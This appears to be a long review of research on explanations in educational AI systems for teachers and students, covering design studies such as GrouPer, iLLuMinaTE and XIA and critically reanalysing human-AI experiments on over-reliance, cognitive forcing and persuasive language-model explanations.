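> The system flags Ana as likely to fail the summer exam. Of the pupils it flags, about three in eight fail, compared with one in 20 of all pupils. Missing homework and the test score counted most, and absences and quiz attempts counted less. If Ana had handed in four of the last five tasks, the system would not have flagged her, but this doesn't mean that handing them in would make her pass. The system used her total test score but not her answers to individual questions, and it has no record of what you have taught.

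The last sentence keeps the explanation faithful. The breakdown by question is the kind of raw data the doctors asked for, but without the warning, the teacher would assume that the model had used it.

If the class hadn't practised rearranging equations, the teacher can discount most of the fall in the test score. That leaves the homework, which is a reason to talk to Ana but not to reteach her the topic one-to-one.

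If the design works, teachers will reject more of the wrong flags when the flag comes last, and accept at least as many of the right ones. Suppose a teacher judges 16 flagged pupils, of whom six failed (right flags) and ten passed (wrong flags). With the flag first, she accepts five right flags and seven wrong ones. If she accepts five right flags and five wrong ones with the flag last, the prediction holds. If she accepts four right flags and five wrong ones, the prediction fails, and she has mostly become more sceptical of all flags.

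Even if the new explanation beats the table, confirmation bias may not be the reason, because the two differ in content as well as in order. A fair test needs four groups, so that each kind of content is shown before the flag to one group and after it to another. If confirmation bias is the problem, putting the flag last should help. Fok and Weld argue that explanations help people by letting them verify an answer. If that is right, the concrete evidence might help, but there is no reason to expect the order to matter.

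The experiment would be hard to run well because its design depends on what a teacher knows about the pupils. The researchers need pupils whose exam results they already know, but the teachers taking part won't know those pupils. The researchers would have to give the teachers a note about each pupil, for example that the pupil took the test a week before the lesson on the topic.

Wang and colleagues recommend starting from the user's reasoning goals and biases, choosing explanations that address them, and then building the interface. They also suggest putting the evidence first and showing how many pupils fail. The foil and the short selection of reasons follow Miller, and the question about what the class had practised follows the teachers in Wei and colleagues' interviews. Pinto and Paquette, in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, recommend considering what users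 know and what they want to achieve. The combination of these ideas, the mixed list, the wording, Ana's figures and the four-group experiment are this report's own illustration and have not been published or tested as a design.

### When teachers ask for something else

A physics teacher with 150 pupils might well reject this explanation. She may want red labels at the top so that she can ignore the other pupils. Van Leeuwen and colleagues discuss this kind of conflict between educational theory and participatory design, in which future users help design the system.

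The case for giving theory priority is that teachers tend to ask for the cues they already use, and some of those aren't diagnostic. Teachers differ in how well they notice relevant cues, and training improves this, so a dashboard based on one group's habits may omit the cues that group overlooks. Van Leeuwen and colleagues cite workshops in which primary teachers didn't look critically at the indicators they were offered, and the resulting design would not have benefited pupils.

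However, teachers have a right to influence tools that affect their work, and they often don't use dashboards others designed for them. They also know things that are missing from theories of explanation. In one of Khosravi and colleagues' case studies, a system commented on nursing students' teamwork in simulations, using rules such as how often to check a patient's vital signs. The educators wanted to adjust these rules to be more lenient with first-year students than with final-year ones. In *Toward the Alignment of Understandability, Reasoning, and Explainability in TEL*, Klein and Röpke go further and plan workshops in which teachers and students design the explanations.

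Van Leeuwen and colleagues propose that teachers describe the setting, their goals and the cues they use, and that researchers use learning theory to decide which measures go on the dashboard. The team then tests whether those measures predict learning. This is sensible, but it leaves the final choice to researchers and assumes that only learning matters. A teacher who suspects bullying may want to know that a pupil has stopped talking in group work, and she is right to want this even though the amount a pupil talks is a poor guide to learning. A better criterion is whether the cue helps with the decision she has to make.

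The dispute about red labels is partly about whether teachers accept more wrong flags when the label comes first. If they don't, the physics teacher should have her labels. If they accept two more in every ten, she is better placed than a theorist to judge whether the time saved is worth the extra mistakes.

### One design, several theories

*Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) called theory-driven explainable AI "hugely promising" but "still a nascent area". Interest has grown since, according to *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of empirical studies. The main weakness of designing from theory is that several theories can recommend the same design. In Wang and colleagues' framework, showing how many pupils fail is a remedy for both availability bias and confirmation bias. A counterfactual could help because people ask why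 one thing happened rather than another, because it reduces anchoring, or because it is quick to check. If it helps teachers reject wrong flags, the result fits all three theories, and the designer won't know which to follow when they recommend different designs.

Few experiments test one theory against another. Chen compared versions of the self-regulation dashboard with and without explanations, but both were based on the same theory, so the comparison could not test that theory. Wei and colleagues compared their full system with a version without explanations and with no tool, but not with a design based on a rival theory. Pinto and Paquette cite a review of explainable models for predicting student performance, which found no studies that had evaluated their explanations.

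A design is sometimes called "theory-driven" only because it follows a list of principles. In *A Computing Education Perspective on AI Explainability*, Issa and Romeike derived explanatory materials for a writing tool from ethics guidelines and an AI literacy framework, then surveyed a small group of students before and after they used the materials. The share who worried that AI could limit people's autonomy fell from 60% to 39%, which Issa and Romeike interpret as reduced fear and improved trust. The share who worried about privacy rose from 60% to 75%, and Issa and Romeike suggest that the materials had made students more aware of a legitimate issue. If a fall and a rise in worry both count as success, the survey could not have shown that the materials failed.

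Predictions from theory sometimes fail. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) tested evaluative AI, Miller's later proposal to show evidence without a recommendation, and found that it did not improve people's decisions. But the proposal draws on several theories of decision-making, so the result doesn't show which theory is wrong, or whether the problem was how the researchers applied them.

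## Systems whose explanations were designed from theory

Several research groups have built educational systems whose explanations follow a theory, or at least a stated idea of what users need. The systems vary widely in how much theory they use. GrouPer, the dashboard that groups pupils by their right and wrong answers, rests on one assumption about what science teachers know. iLLuMinaTE turns several theories of explanation into instructions for a language model. Most of the groups then asked people what they thought of the results. Only one, in a study of trainee teachers, measured whether users' judgements became more accurate.

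### Explaining a group by its questions

Feldman-Maggor and colleagues assumed that teachers either know the questions in an activity or can work out what skills each one requires. If so, an explanation that names the important questions should make sense to them without any statistics. GrouPer's explanations take three steps:

1. An algorithm called K-means puts each pupil in the group whose average answers are closest to the pupil's own. Only a right answer on the first attempt counts as right, and a skipped question counts as wrong.
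2. A second model, a random forest (many decision trees that vote), learns to predict each pupil's group from the same answers.
3. SHAP identifies the questions that most influenced the forest's choice of group.

On the 13-question stoichiometry activity, the researchers trained 100 forests, which on average predicted the K-means group for 92.2% of the pupils held back for testing. This accuracy is high, but the explanation describes the forest, not K-means. For about 8 pupils in 100, or two or three in a class of 30, the forest would choose a different group from the one on the teacher's screen. These errors hardly affect the description of a whole group, but they matter if the teacher asks why Ana is in group 3.

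The second model may not be necessary. K-means compares a pupil's answers with each group's averages, question by question, and adds up the squared differences. Suppose 90% of group 1 and 20% of group 3 got question 9 right, and Ana got it wrong. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, her squared difference on question 9 is 0.9² = 0.81 from group 1 and 0.2² = 0.04 from group 3, so this question brings her 0.77 closer to group 3. Repeating this calculation for all 13 questions would show exactly why the program put her in group 3 and not group 1. It would also avoid Rudin's objection that a second model can misrepresent the first.

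The researchers found that pupils in the same group had similar rankings of important questions. But the rankings for groups 1 and 3 were also similar to each other. Questions 9, 6, 8 and 5 mattered most for both, although most of group 1 got them right and most of group 3 got questions 9, 8 and 5 wrong. A list of important questions could look almost the same for pupils who are ready for harder work and pupils who need help, so the teacher also has to see how each group answered.

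Feldman-Maggor and colleagues showed two mock-ups to 12 teachers, in interviews of 45 to 60 minutes. One ranked the questions for the whole activity, and the other ranked them for each group. The researchers sorted 19 comments as follows:

| Teachers' view | Ranking for the whole activity | Ranking for each group |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the explanation and its display | 6 | 5 |
| Accepted the explanation but not its display | 2 | 3 |
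| Undecided | 3 | 0 |

The researchers had expected teachers to find the ranking for the whole activity hard to use, but six teachers accepted it. One teacher who disliked the chart for each group asked instead for a sentence saying that most of this group got the question right and the other groups didn't. Such a sentence is friendlier and a better explanation, because it shows whether the group did better or worse than the others, which importance scores leave out.

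The interviews used lesson planning as a scenario, but the researchers didn't compare plans teachers made with and without the rankings. So the assumption behind GrouPer remains untested. A chemistry teacher may see at once that questions 5, 8 and 9 all involve converting grams to moles, or she may learn only that these three questions are important.

### Writing theories into a prompt

Records of online study are harder to interpret than exam questions. Few teachers would know what to do with "regularity_peak_dayhour", a measure of how far a student's work clusters around a particular hour. Swamy, Romano and colleagues (2024), in *iLLuMinaTE*, have a language model translate such measures into advice:

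1. A neural network predicts whether a student will pass an online course, using 45 measures of behaviour from the first five weeks.
2. LIME or one of two counterfactual methods finds the measures that mattered for this student.
3. A language model receives those results, some of the student's data and the course outline. It writes a report, following instructions based on a theory of explanation.
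4. A second prompt shortens the report to at most 200 words of feedback.

The instructions in the third step differ by theory. One is to leave out causes the student already knows about. Another, from the "abnormal conditions" theory, is to choose causes that are unusual, recent and under the student's control. A third, as in Miller's account, is to explain why one thing happened rather than another. One version, included for comparison, has only the instruction "Let's think step-by-step." The fourth step uses a recommendation from research on feedback to tell students what their goal is, how they are doing and what to do next. It also uses the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation, such as not saying things without enough evidence.

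Swamy and colleagues generated 21,915 explanations with three language models and had GPT-4o check whether they followed the instructions. On a sample, its answers agreed with human experts' about 95% of the time. The average score was at least 82% for every combination of theory and explanation method. But GPT-4o checked, for example, whether the causes in an explanation were chosen for being abnormal, and an explanation can pass that check even if its causes aren't abnormal.

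In one published example, all three language models received the same results for a student whom the neural network expected to pass, with instructions to look for abnormal conditions. GPT-4o wrote that the student's engagement in week 5 was notably low, and Gemma 2 wrote that the student had attended unusually few sessions, but Llama 3 praised the student's unusually high engagement. The number of sessions was 0.09 on a scale from 0 (the lowest in the course) to 1 (the highest). Whether that is unusual depends on the other students, and the prompt didn't include an average, so the models guessed at the comparison the theory called for. Adding the course median would probably solve this particular problem.

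To find out which explanations students preferred, the researchers recruited 114 university students online. The participants read explanations of real students' predicted results as if the results were their own. Each time, they chose between three explanations from iLLuMinaTE and a standard one, a chart with a short text. They chose one from iLLuMinaTE 89.52% of the time. Picking at random would have given 75%, so the preference is clear but less overwhelming than it first appears.

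It is less clear what participants preferred about the iLLuMinaTE texts. A typical standard explanation gave a 74.54% chance of passing and then defined the most important measures. The iLLuMinaTE texts addressed the student in the tone of a kind professor and recommended work for the coming weeks. The prompt included an instruction to leave out the prediction. Participants may have liked advice more than explanations. Their ratings also didn't differ significantly between the study's six versions of iLLuMinaTE, one of which was the step-by-step version with no theory of explanation. All six used the same research on feedback in the final step, and that research may have contributed more to the preference than the theories did.

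The participants were students, who face a different decision from teachers. A student told to attempt more problems loses little if the prediction was wrong, but a teacher with time to help five students has to decide which predictions to believe. The participants never learned which predictions were right, so the study can't show whether the preferred texts made them better at rejecting wrong ones.

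The researchers also simulated what would happen if students followed the advice. Participants picked an action, such as attempting more problems, and the researchers raised the matching measures in the data and reran a prediction model. Predicted performance rose by 13.5% to 20.7%, depending on the explanation method. But the model learned correlations, not causes, so the same actions may help real students less than the simulation suggests.

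### Testing the theory separately

A study can test a theory better by comparing two prompts that differ only in whether they use it. In *Improving Course Recommendation Systems with Explainable AI*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison at an engineering school in Singapore. Their system uses a student's earlier grades and the course descriptions to recommend university courses, and a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, explains each recommendation.

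The theory comes from the psychologist Denis Hilton, who holds that an explanation should fill a gap in the listener's knowledge. Li and colleagues took this to mean that the text should connect the recommended course with courses the student has already taken. Three instructors rated explanations from four prompts on a scale from 1 to 6:

| Prompt | Instructions | Course description | Relevance theory | Clarity | Effectiveness | Relevance | Specificity |
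|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Act as an adviser | Learning outcomes | No | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| B | Reason in steps | Learning outcomes | No | 4.6 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| C | Reason in steps | Learning outcomes | Yes | 5.2 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| D | Reason in steps | Topics | Yes | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.2 |

Prompts B and C differ only in the theory, which raised the ratings by 0.6 for clarity and by 1.1 to 1.3 for the other criteria. Replacing learning outcomes with a list of topics, as in prompt D, added only 0.2 or 0.3. Li and colleagues stress the value of detailed course content, but the theory raised the ratings much more.

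Some of this gain is close to guaranteed. Under the theory, the language model has to link the new course to earlier ones, and the relevance criterion is whether the explanation does that accurately. The instructors also disagreed a good deal, with agreement scores of 0.22 for clarity and 0.59 for specificity, where 1 is perfect agreement. The most experienced instructor, a course coordinator, gave lower ratings than the other two. Li and colleagues conclude that the explanations help people who know less about the courses, but people who know the courses well are also better at spotting weak reasons. One explanation from prompt D, for example, treats having completed several engineering courses as proof that the student is capable of independent research.

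A bigger problem is that the language model gets the student's grades, the course descriptions and the recommendation, but no information about why the recommender chose the course. It has to produce its own reasons why the course suits the student, and it could probably do so for many courses that the recommender ranked near the bottom. The researchers could test this by asking it to explain some of those courses too. If instructors rated these explanations just as highly, the ratings would not show whether a recommendation was good. iLLuMinaTE is better in this respect because its language model at least starts from the output of a method that analyzes the predictor.

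### Reasons, sources and confidence for essay marks

Keulemans, Meller and colleagues (2026), in *The X-AIssessment Assistant*, combine several kinds of explanation on one screen. The tool, a prototype from KU Leuven in Belgium, uses GPT-4o to mark short essays by first-year students of education, with a separate prompt for each criterion in the mark scheme. Earlier research and workshops with 15 specialists led to four main features:

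- A written rationale for each criterion. Earlier research suggested that this would be more useful than highlighted words.
- References to the course materials, which the marker can open. Specialists in educational technology worried that the AI would mark students on its general knowledge instead of what the course had taught.
- A coloured graph of the AI's confidence in each score, and a report on how closely its scores matched human scores in earlier years.
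- A box to tick for each criterion, so that the marker has to accept or edit every score.

Keulemans and colleagues acknowledge that the rationales don't directly show how the model reaches its scores, but count them as explanations in a broader sense because they make the scores easier to understand.

Seven teaching assistants tried the prototype in a group session. They appreciated the explanations in principle, but four were concerned about workload. Each rationale was short, but together they took too long to read. With six criteria and 50 words for each, a marker would have to read 300 extra words per essay, which could double the reading for a short essay. The assistants agreed that they wouldn't use a tool that was slower than marking by hand.

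Three assistants thought that the AI could save time on formal criteria, such as language and referencing style. "You can almost blindly accept it," one of them said. The quality report showed that the AI agreed with human markers less on language than on content. Even after the researchers told them this, the assistants preferred to leave the formal criteria to the AI. Low agreement doesn't prove that the AI was wrong, since human markers can be inconsistent about language too. But nobody should accept its scores blindly until someone has checked whether the AI or the markers caused the disagreement. The case also suggests that teachers may not adjust their reliance on a system as soon as they see its record, since these assistants already had a view of what language models are good at and kept it after hearing one result from the report.

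The tick boxes wouldn't stop them either. A marker with 60 essays and six criteria has 360 boxes to tick, and can tick them all without reading anything. Another assistant suggested that the teacher mark first and see the AI's score afterwards, which resembles Wang and colleagues' advice to put the evidence before the prediction. Keulemans and colleagues are considering letting markers show or hide the AI's score. That would help careful markers, but those who want to accept the score blindly would leave it showing.

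Theory played a limited part in the design of the prototype. The researchers used the theory of planned behaviour, from psychology, to organise what the assistants said. According to this theory, people's intention to do something depends on their attitude to it, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have. This can explain why an assistant would or wouldn't use the tool, but it doesn't predict which explanation would help her notice a wrong mark.

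Of the four features, the references are the most likely to do that, because the marker can open the source and see whether it supports the rationale. *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* (2026) describes a dashboard that takes the opposite approach, summarising students' conversations with an AI without showing the conversations themselves. One instructor praised this for protecting privacy. Six instructors rated the dashboard's usefulness 4.5 out of 5 on average, though instructors also said its conclusions were harder to judge because they couldn't see the students' prompts and the AI's answers.

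### The same explanation for teachers and pupils

In *Designing Visual Explanations and Learner Controls to Engage Adolescents*, a team led by Jeroen Ooge developed explanations for a platform that recommends exercises in maths and languages. The team ran four small studies in Belgium, with 28 participants in total. An early prototype showed each topic as a branch, with its exercises as dots in order of difficulty and a label marking the pupil's current level. The "why" explanation highlighted the recommended exercises near that label. A "what-if" explanation showed how far the label would move if the pupil got all the recommended exercises right.

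All six adolescents who tried this version were confused by the dots, at least at first. Five still understood that the recommendations depended on their earlier answers and their level. The sixth thought the dots were other pupils and concluded that the platform made its recommendations by comparing pupils. Teachers and education specialists doubted that pupils needed the "why" explanation at all, and one said that "students just want to know which exercises they should solve."

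Ooge and colleagues therefore removed it from the pupils' version. They kept the what-if explanation and added a slider for choosing harder or easier exercises. In the last study, five of six pupils preferred the version that combined the two. The what-if explanation shows only the best case, which could set impossible goals, so the researchers suggest adding the expected or worst outcome.

The specialists thought "why" explanations would be more useful to teachers. The display could help them answer parents' questions and show them how the platform chooses exercises, which pupils need help and which exercises are causing problems. One participant also wanted to use it to plan when pupils should move from one topic to another. Most of these uses have little to do with judging a recommendation, and a teacher could monitor her class with the same display even if the platform recommended nothing.

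The evidence about teachers is weaker than the evidence about adolescents, whom the researchers watched using the prototypes. The specialists discussed a design meant for pupils, and none of them used it to supervise a class. The researchers describe only one of the seven as a current teacher. The others, several of whom had taught before, included a deputy head, researchers and people in educational publishing. We can reasonably conclude that these pupils had little use for the "why" explanation, but we can only guess whether it would improve teachers' decisions.

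### Letting teachers test a diagnosis

A teacher can do more with an explanation if she can change something and see what happens. Wei and colleagues built this ability into XIA, which estimates how well a pupil has mastered a topic. One of its designers, Brian Lim, also co-wrote Wang and colleagues' framework for designing explanations from theory.

XIA's contrastive explanation lets the teacher change a pupil's answers and see how the estimate of the pupil's mastery changes. In one example, a pupil who got question 1 right and questions 2 and 3 wrong has an estimated mastery of 40%. If the pupil had got only question 2 right, the estimate would be 34%, so question 1 carries more weight than question 2. The explanation is faithful to the model because the software recalculates the estimate from the changed answers.

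The counterfactual explanation starts instead from an estimate the teacher enters, and shows the answers that a pupil at that level would most likely have given. In another example, XIA puts a pupil's mastery at 52%, but the teacher thinks it is closer to 34%. XIA then predicts that a pupil at 34% would probably have got all three questions wrong. One trainee teacher, who had put a pupil at 30%, began to doubt that estimate after seeing a similar result.

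The trainee may have given in too easily. Suppose, as a simplification, that 34% mastery means a 34% chance of getting each question right. The most likely result on three questions is then three wrong answers, with a probability of 0.66³, or 29%. But the pupil has a 71% chance of getting at least one right, so one right answer is no reason to give up an estimate of 34%. A fairer explanation would show how probable the pupil's actual answers are under each estimate.

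Wei and colleagues tested XIA on 21 trainee teachers in three groups of seven. The trainees estimated pupils' mastery on a scale from 0 to 1, saw a demonstration of the system, and then estimated the mastery of new pupils. The average error fell by 0.063 in the group that used XIA with explanations, by 0.033 in the group that had only its statistics, and by 0.013 in the group with no tool. Only the first fall was statistically significant, and the falls didn't differ significantly between groups, so the study doesn't show that the explanations helped.

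The measure of error also favours people who agree with XIA. Nobody can observe mastery directly, so the researchers used estimates from the same type of model that XIA uses, based on about 25 questions per topic. These are presumably better than estimates from a short test. Still, if the model tends to overrate pupils who guess well, trainees who learn to overrate them too will seem more accurate. The pupils' results on a later test, or what they could explain in an interview, would be a better measure.

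### What small design studies can find

These designs all express the system's output in terms that their users already know, such as exam questions, course topics, marking criteria or levels of mastery. The designers moved from data-driven towards domain-driven explanations. This makes an explanation easier to read, though not always easier to check. Explanations from GrouPer and the X-AIssessment Assistant are easier to check because a teacher can look at the questions or open the source.

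The reactions also suggest that users object more to the amount of text than to text itself. Some GrouPer teachers wanted sentences in place of a chart, but this meant only one sentence for each of four groups. The teaching assistants, who complained about having too much to read, had six rationales for each of 60 essays. Several of the adolescents in Belgium, however, skipped even the short text above the charts.

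Small studies are good at uncovering problems like these. If a problem affects a third of users, the chance that at least one of seven participants will run into it is 1 − (2/3)⁷, or 94%. If it affects one user in ten, the chance is still 52%. Participants can also mention things the designers hadn't thought of, like the assistant who wanted the teacher to mark first.

Such studies give poor estimates of how common a problem is. Four of the seven teaching assistants mentioned workload as a problem. Even if the seven were a random sample of all teaching assistants, which they weren't, the true share could be anywhere from about 18% to 90%. Rankings of designs that only three people have rated are just as uncertain.

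Measuring reliance takes far more data. Suppose teachers reject 40% of a system's wrong recommendations, and a new explanation would raise this to 55%. A researcher would need about 170 judgements of wrong recommendations with the explanation and 170 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual significance level. If the system is wrong one time in ten, that means 1,700 judgements in each condition, or 57 teachers making 30 each. The researcher can reduce the number by including more wrong recommendations than teachers would normally see, but this may make the teachers more suspicious than usual. Judgements by the same teacher tend to be alike, so the study would need more teachers than this calculation suggests.

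## Experiments on explanations outside education

Testing whether explanations help people reject wrong advice takes many judgements, so researchers outside education pay people online to do short tasks with an AI's help. The researchers know the right answers and usually choose which of the AI's suggestions will be wrong, so they can count how often people accept right and wrong suggestions. In some of these experiments, explanations led people to accept more wrong advice. In others they made no difference, and in a few they helped people reject it.

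### Accepting right and wrong advice alike

In early experiments, people who received AI advice with explanations did better than people working alone, which seemed to favour explanations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI alone had done better still. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the AI 75%, and the AI alone 87%. Anything that made people follow the AI more often, even a bad explanation, would have raised their score.

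Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. The researchers recruited 1,626 people and, after screening, had about 100 in each condition. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer with its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was usually highlighted words that supported the AI's answer. For the LSAT, it was a short argument that a person had written.

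On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, higher than either alone, but those who also saw the highlights scored 88%. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. Highlights chosen by a person did no better than the AI's own, but 70% of participants who saw them on the beer task called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the answer and confidence.

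On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. These effects roughly cancelled out in the overall scores.

The book reviews were an exception, because when the AI was wrong about a review, people did 5% better with the explanation than without it. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that most people judged correctly on their own. Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants noticed the obvious errors and began to rely on the AI less. A persuasive explanation may therefore do little harm when the user is good at the cases the AI gets wrong.

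### Making people think first

If people accept explanations without examining them, one remedy is to make them think before they see the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each photo of a meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. The AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals, and its explanations showed how much each suggested replacement would reduce carbohydrates and how similar its flavour was.

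In two ordinary designs, the suggestion and explanation appeared at once. Three other designs used cognitive forcing: participants had to click to see the suggestion, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds. The researchers analysed these three designs as one category, and found no significant differences between them when they compared them separately. The results for picking the ingredient were:

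| | No AI | Explained advice at once | Explained advice, thinking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

People who thought first accepted fewer wrong suggestions, but their overall score hardly changed. A quarter of the suggestions were wrong, so a gain of 19 points on those should have raised the overall score by nearly five points. The overall score rose by only one, which implies that thinking first lowered their score by about five points on the meals the AI got right. When the AI was wrong, they still found the right ingredient much less often than people who had no AI.

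Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The averages support this only weakly. On five-point scales, trust was 3.72 with the thinking-first designs and 3.91 without them, and willingness to use the system was 3.62 versus 3.78, but neither difference was significant. People did find the thinking-first designs significantly more complex. More clearly, participants who trusted or liked the system more did worse on the meals it got wrong, so a developer who chose the design users liked most could easily choose a worse one.

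The researchers also checked whether thinking first mainly helps people who enjoy mental effort. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy mental effort went from 2% to 11% correct on the whole task, including the replacement, while the others went from 3% to 6%, a rise that could be chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient. No group saw the AI's advice without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations contributed to the over-reliance.

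### When the explanation shows the mistake

The best-known positive result comes from maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues. They were testing their theory that people check an answer when checking is worth the effort. Across five experiments, 731 people tried to identify the real exit among four, with an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the exit the AI chose. Others also saw its route drawn on the maze, or a list of directions such as "left, up, right".

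In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, the drawn route reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy. It made no difference in the smallest mazes, as the researchers had predicted, because those were easy to solve anyway. The researchers had also predicted that it would reduce over-reliance in the medium mazes, but it didn't. The written directions contained the same information as the drawing but didn't reduce over-reliance in mazes of any size. Raising the bonus for each correct answer from one cent to 50 cents reduced over-reliance.

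In another version, the drawn route turned blue where it crossed a wall, and over-reliance fell to zero. Only 15 people saw this version, but the result is unsurprising because they could see from the blue line that the AI was wrong.

These mazes are an unusually favourable test for explanations, because whenever the AI gave the wrong exit, its route went through a wall, and anyone who followed the route carefully would find the mistake. But a rationale for an essay mark can be wrong even if every statement in it is true. For example, it might quote three weak sentences accurately and ignore the strong paragraph after them.

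### What the meta-analyses found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measures each result with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. People with an AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, which would put the average assisted person ahead of about 74% of unassisted people. But people with an AI did worse, by 0.23, than the better of the person alone or the AI alone.

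The result depended strongly on which of them that was. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same interface for different tasks and found both patterns:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
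| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

In Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, experiments with explanations did not have significantly better or worse results than experiments without them, and the same was true of showing the AI's confidence. These results don't fully support their suggestion that researchers should give both less attention. The analysis measured overall performance, which can stay the same while people catch fewer errors, as happened with the beer reviews in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. It also averaged results across drawn routes, highlighted words and SHAP charts, which could hide the effect of a kind of explanation that works.

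The same researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and read the papers and extract 1,955 results from 420 of them. The overall pattern was similar. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. This time, people gained more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

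This is weaker evidence for explanations than it looks. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, did not correct for testing many factors, and warn that experiments with explanations may differ in other ways from those without. They report no such link between explanations and whether the person and the AI together did better than the better of the two alone. A language model's explanation may also contain much of the work, such as the steps of a calculation, so it could help people do the task without helping them judge the AI's answer.

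### Arguments for one side and for both

Language models can write a convincing case for almost any answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how this affects people who can't easily check the answer themselves. They recruited people who had finished high school and showed them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant saw eight problems with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong, and participants had to say which. There were five conditions, with 25 people in each:

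| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Answer and arguments for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Answer and a summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

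Only the one-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about four points, while two-sided arguments lowered it by about seven. Palod and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

The paper's own figures don't support this. An explanation that merely persuaded people would raise acceptance of right and wrong answers equally, so the difference between the two rates, shown in the last column, would stay at about six points. That difference grew with every kind of explanation, and it grew as much with the full reasoning as with two-sided arguments. Participants who saw the full reasoning accepted wrong answers about as often as those who saw only the answer, but accepted many more of the right ones.

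The experiment is also small, with only about 100 judgements of wrong answers in each condition, so chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 14 points. The benefit of two-sided arguments is plausible, but a reduction of seven points doesn't establish it. Bansal and colleagues had tried something similar by highlighting words for both possible answers. This reduced over-reliance a little in their pilot study but didn't significantly improve accuracy in the main experiment.

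Palod and colleagues also asked whether each explanation had helped participants understand how the AI reached its answer. When participants found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% of them correctly. When they didn't find it helpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Reasoning that leads to a wrong answer may be harder to follow, which would make confusion a useful warning, so these results don't show that unhelpful reasoning is better. A tool that rewrites the reasoning as a clear summary could remove that warning.

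Palod and colleagues cite two related experiments from 2025. Sunnie Kim and others found that language models' explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. Jessica Bo and others tested several ways to discourage over-reliance on a language model and found that they reduced over-reliance but did not improve appropriate reliance.

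### Understanding, and the feeling of understanding

A counterfactual explanation usually names a single alternative, such as "the AI would have valued this house €50,000 lower if it had 95 square metres of living space". An interval counterfactual gives a range, such as 90 to 100 square metres. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) compared the two in an experiment where 236 people estimated Dutch house prices. A third group saw SHAP scores and a fourth saw no explanation.

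First, participants priced 20 houses after seeing the AI's prediction and any explanation their group received. Those with intervals came significantly closer to the true price than those without explanations. Those with single counterfactuals or SHAP scores were also closer, but not significantly. Later, participants decided whether they or the AI should price each house, and again only the interval group chose the AI significantly more often than the group without explanations.

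The differences between the three kinds of explanation were not significant, so the experiment doesn't show that intervals work better than single counterfactuals, although Röber and colleagues describe the result as clear evidence that intervals are superior. The AI also generally priced houses more accurately than the participants did, so they could have improved by moving closer to its predictions without understanding it any better. Midway through the experiment, participants had to guess what the AI would predict for 20 new houses, which is a more direct test of understanding. None of the explanations made a significant difference to how well they guessed.

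Choosing the AI more often was sensible because it was more accurate. But the researchers didn't vary its accuracy, so they couldn't test whether intervals help people notice when an AI is unreliable.

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) addresses a different problem, that many people can't read the charts explanation software produces. In the study, 128 people saw seven such charts, including SHAP and LIME charts, once alone and once with a text by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. With the text, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. The gains were largest among people who rarely used such charts.

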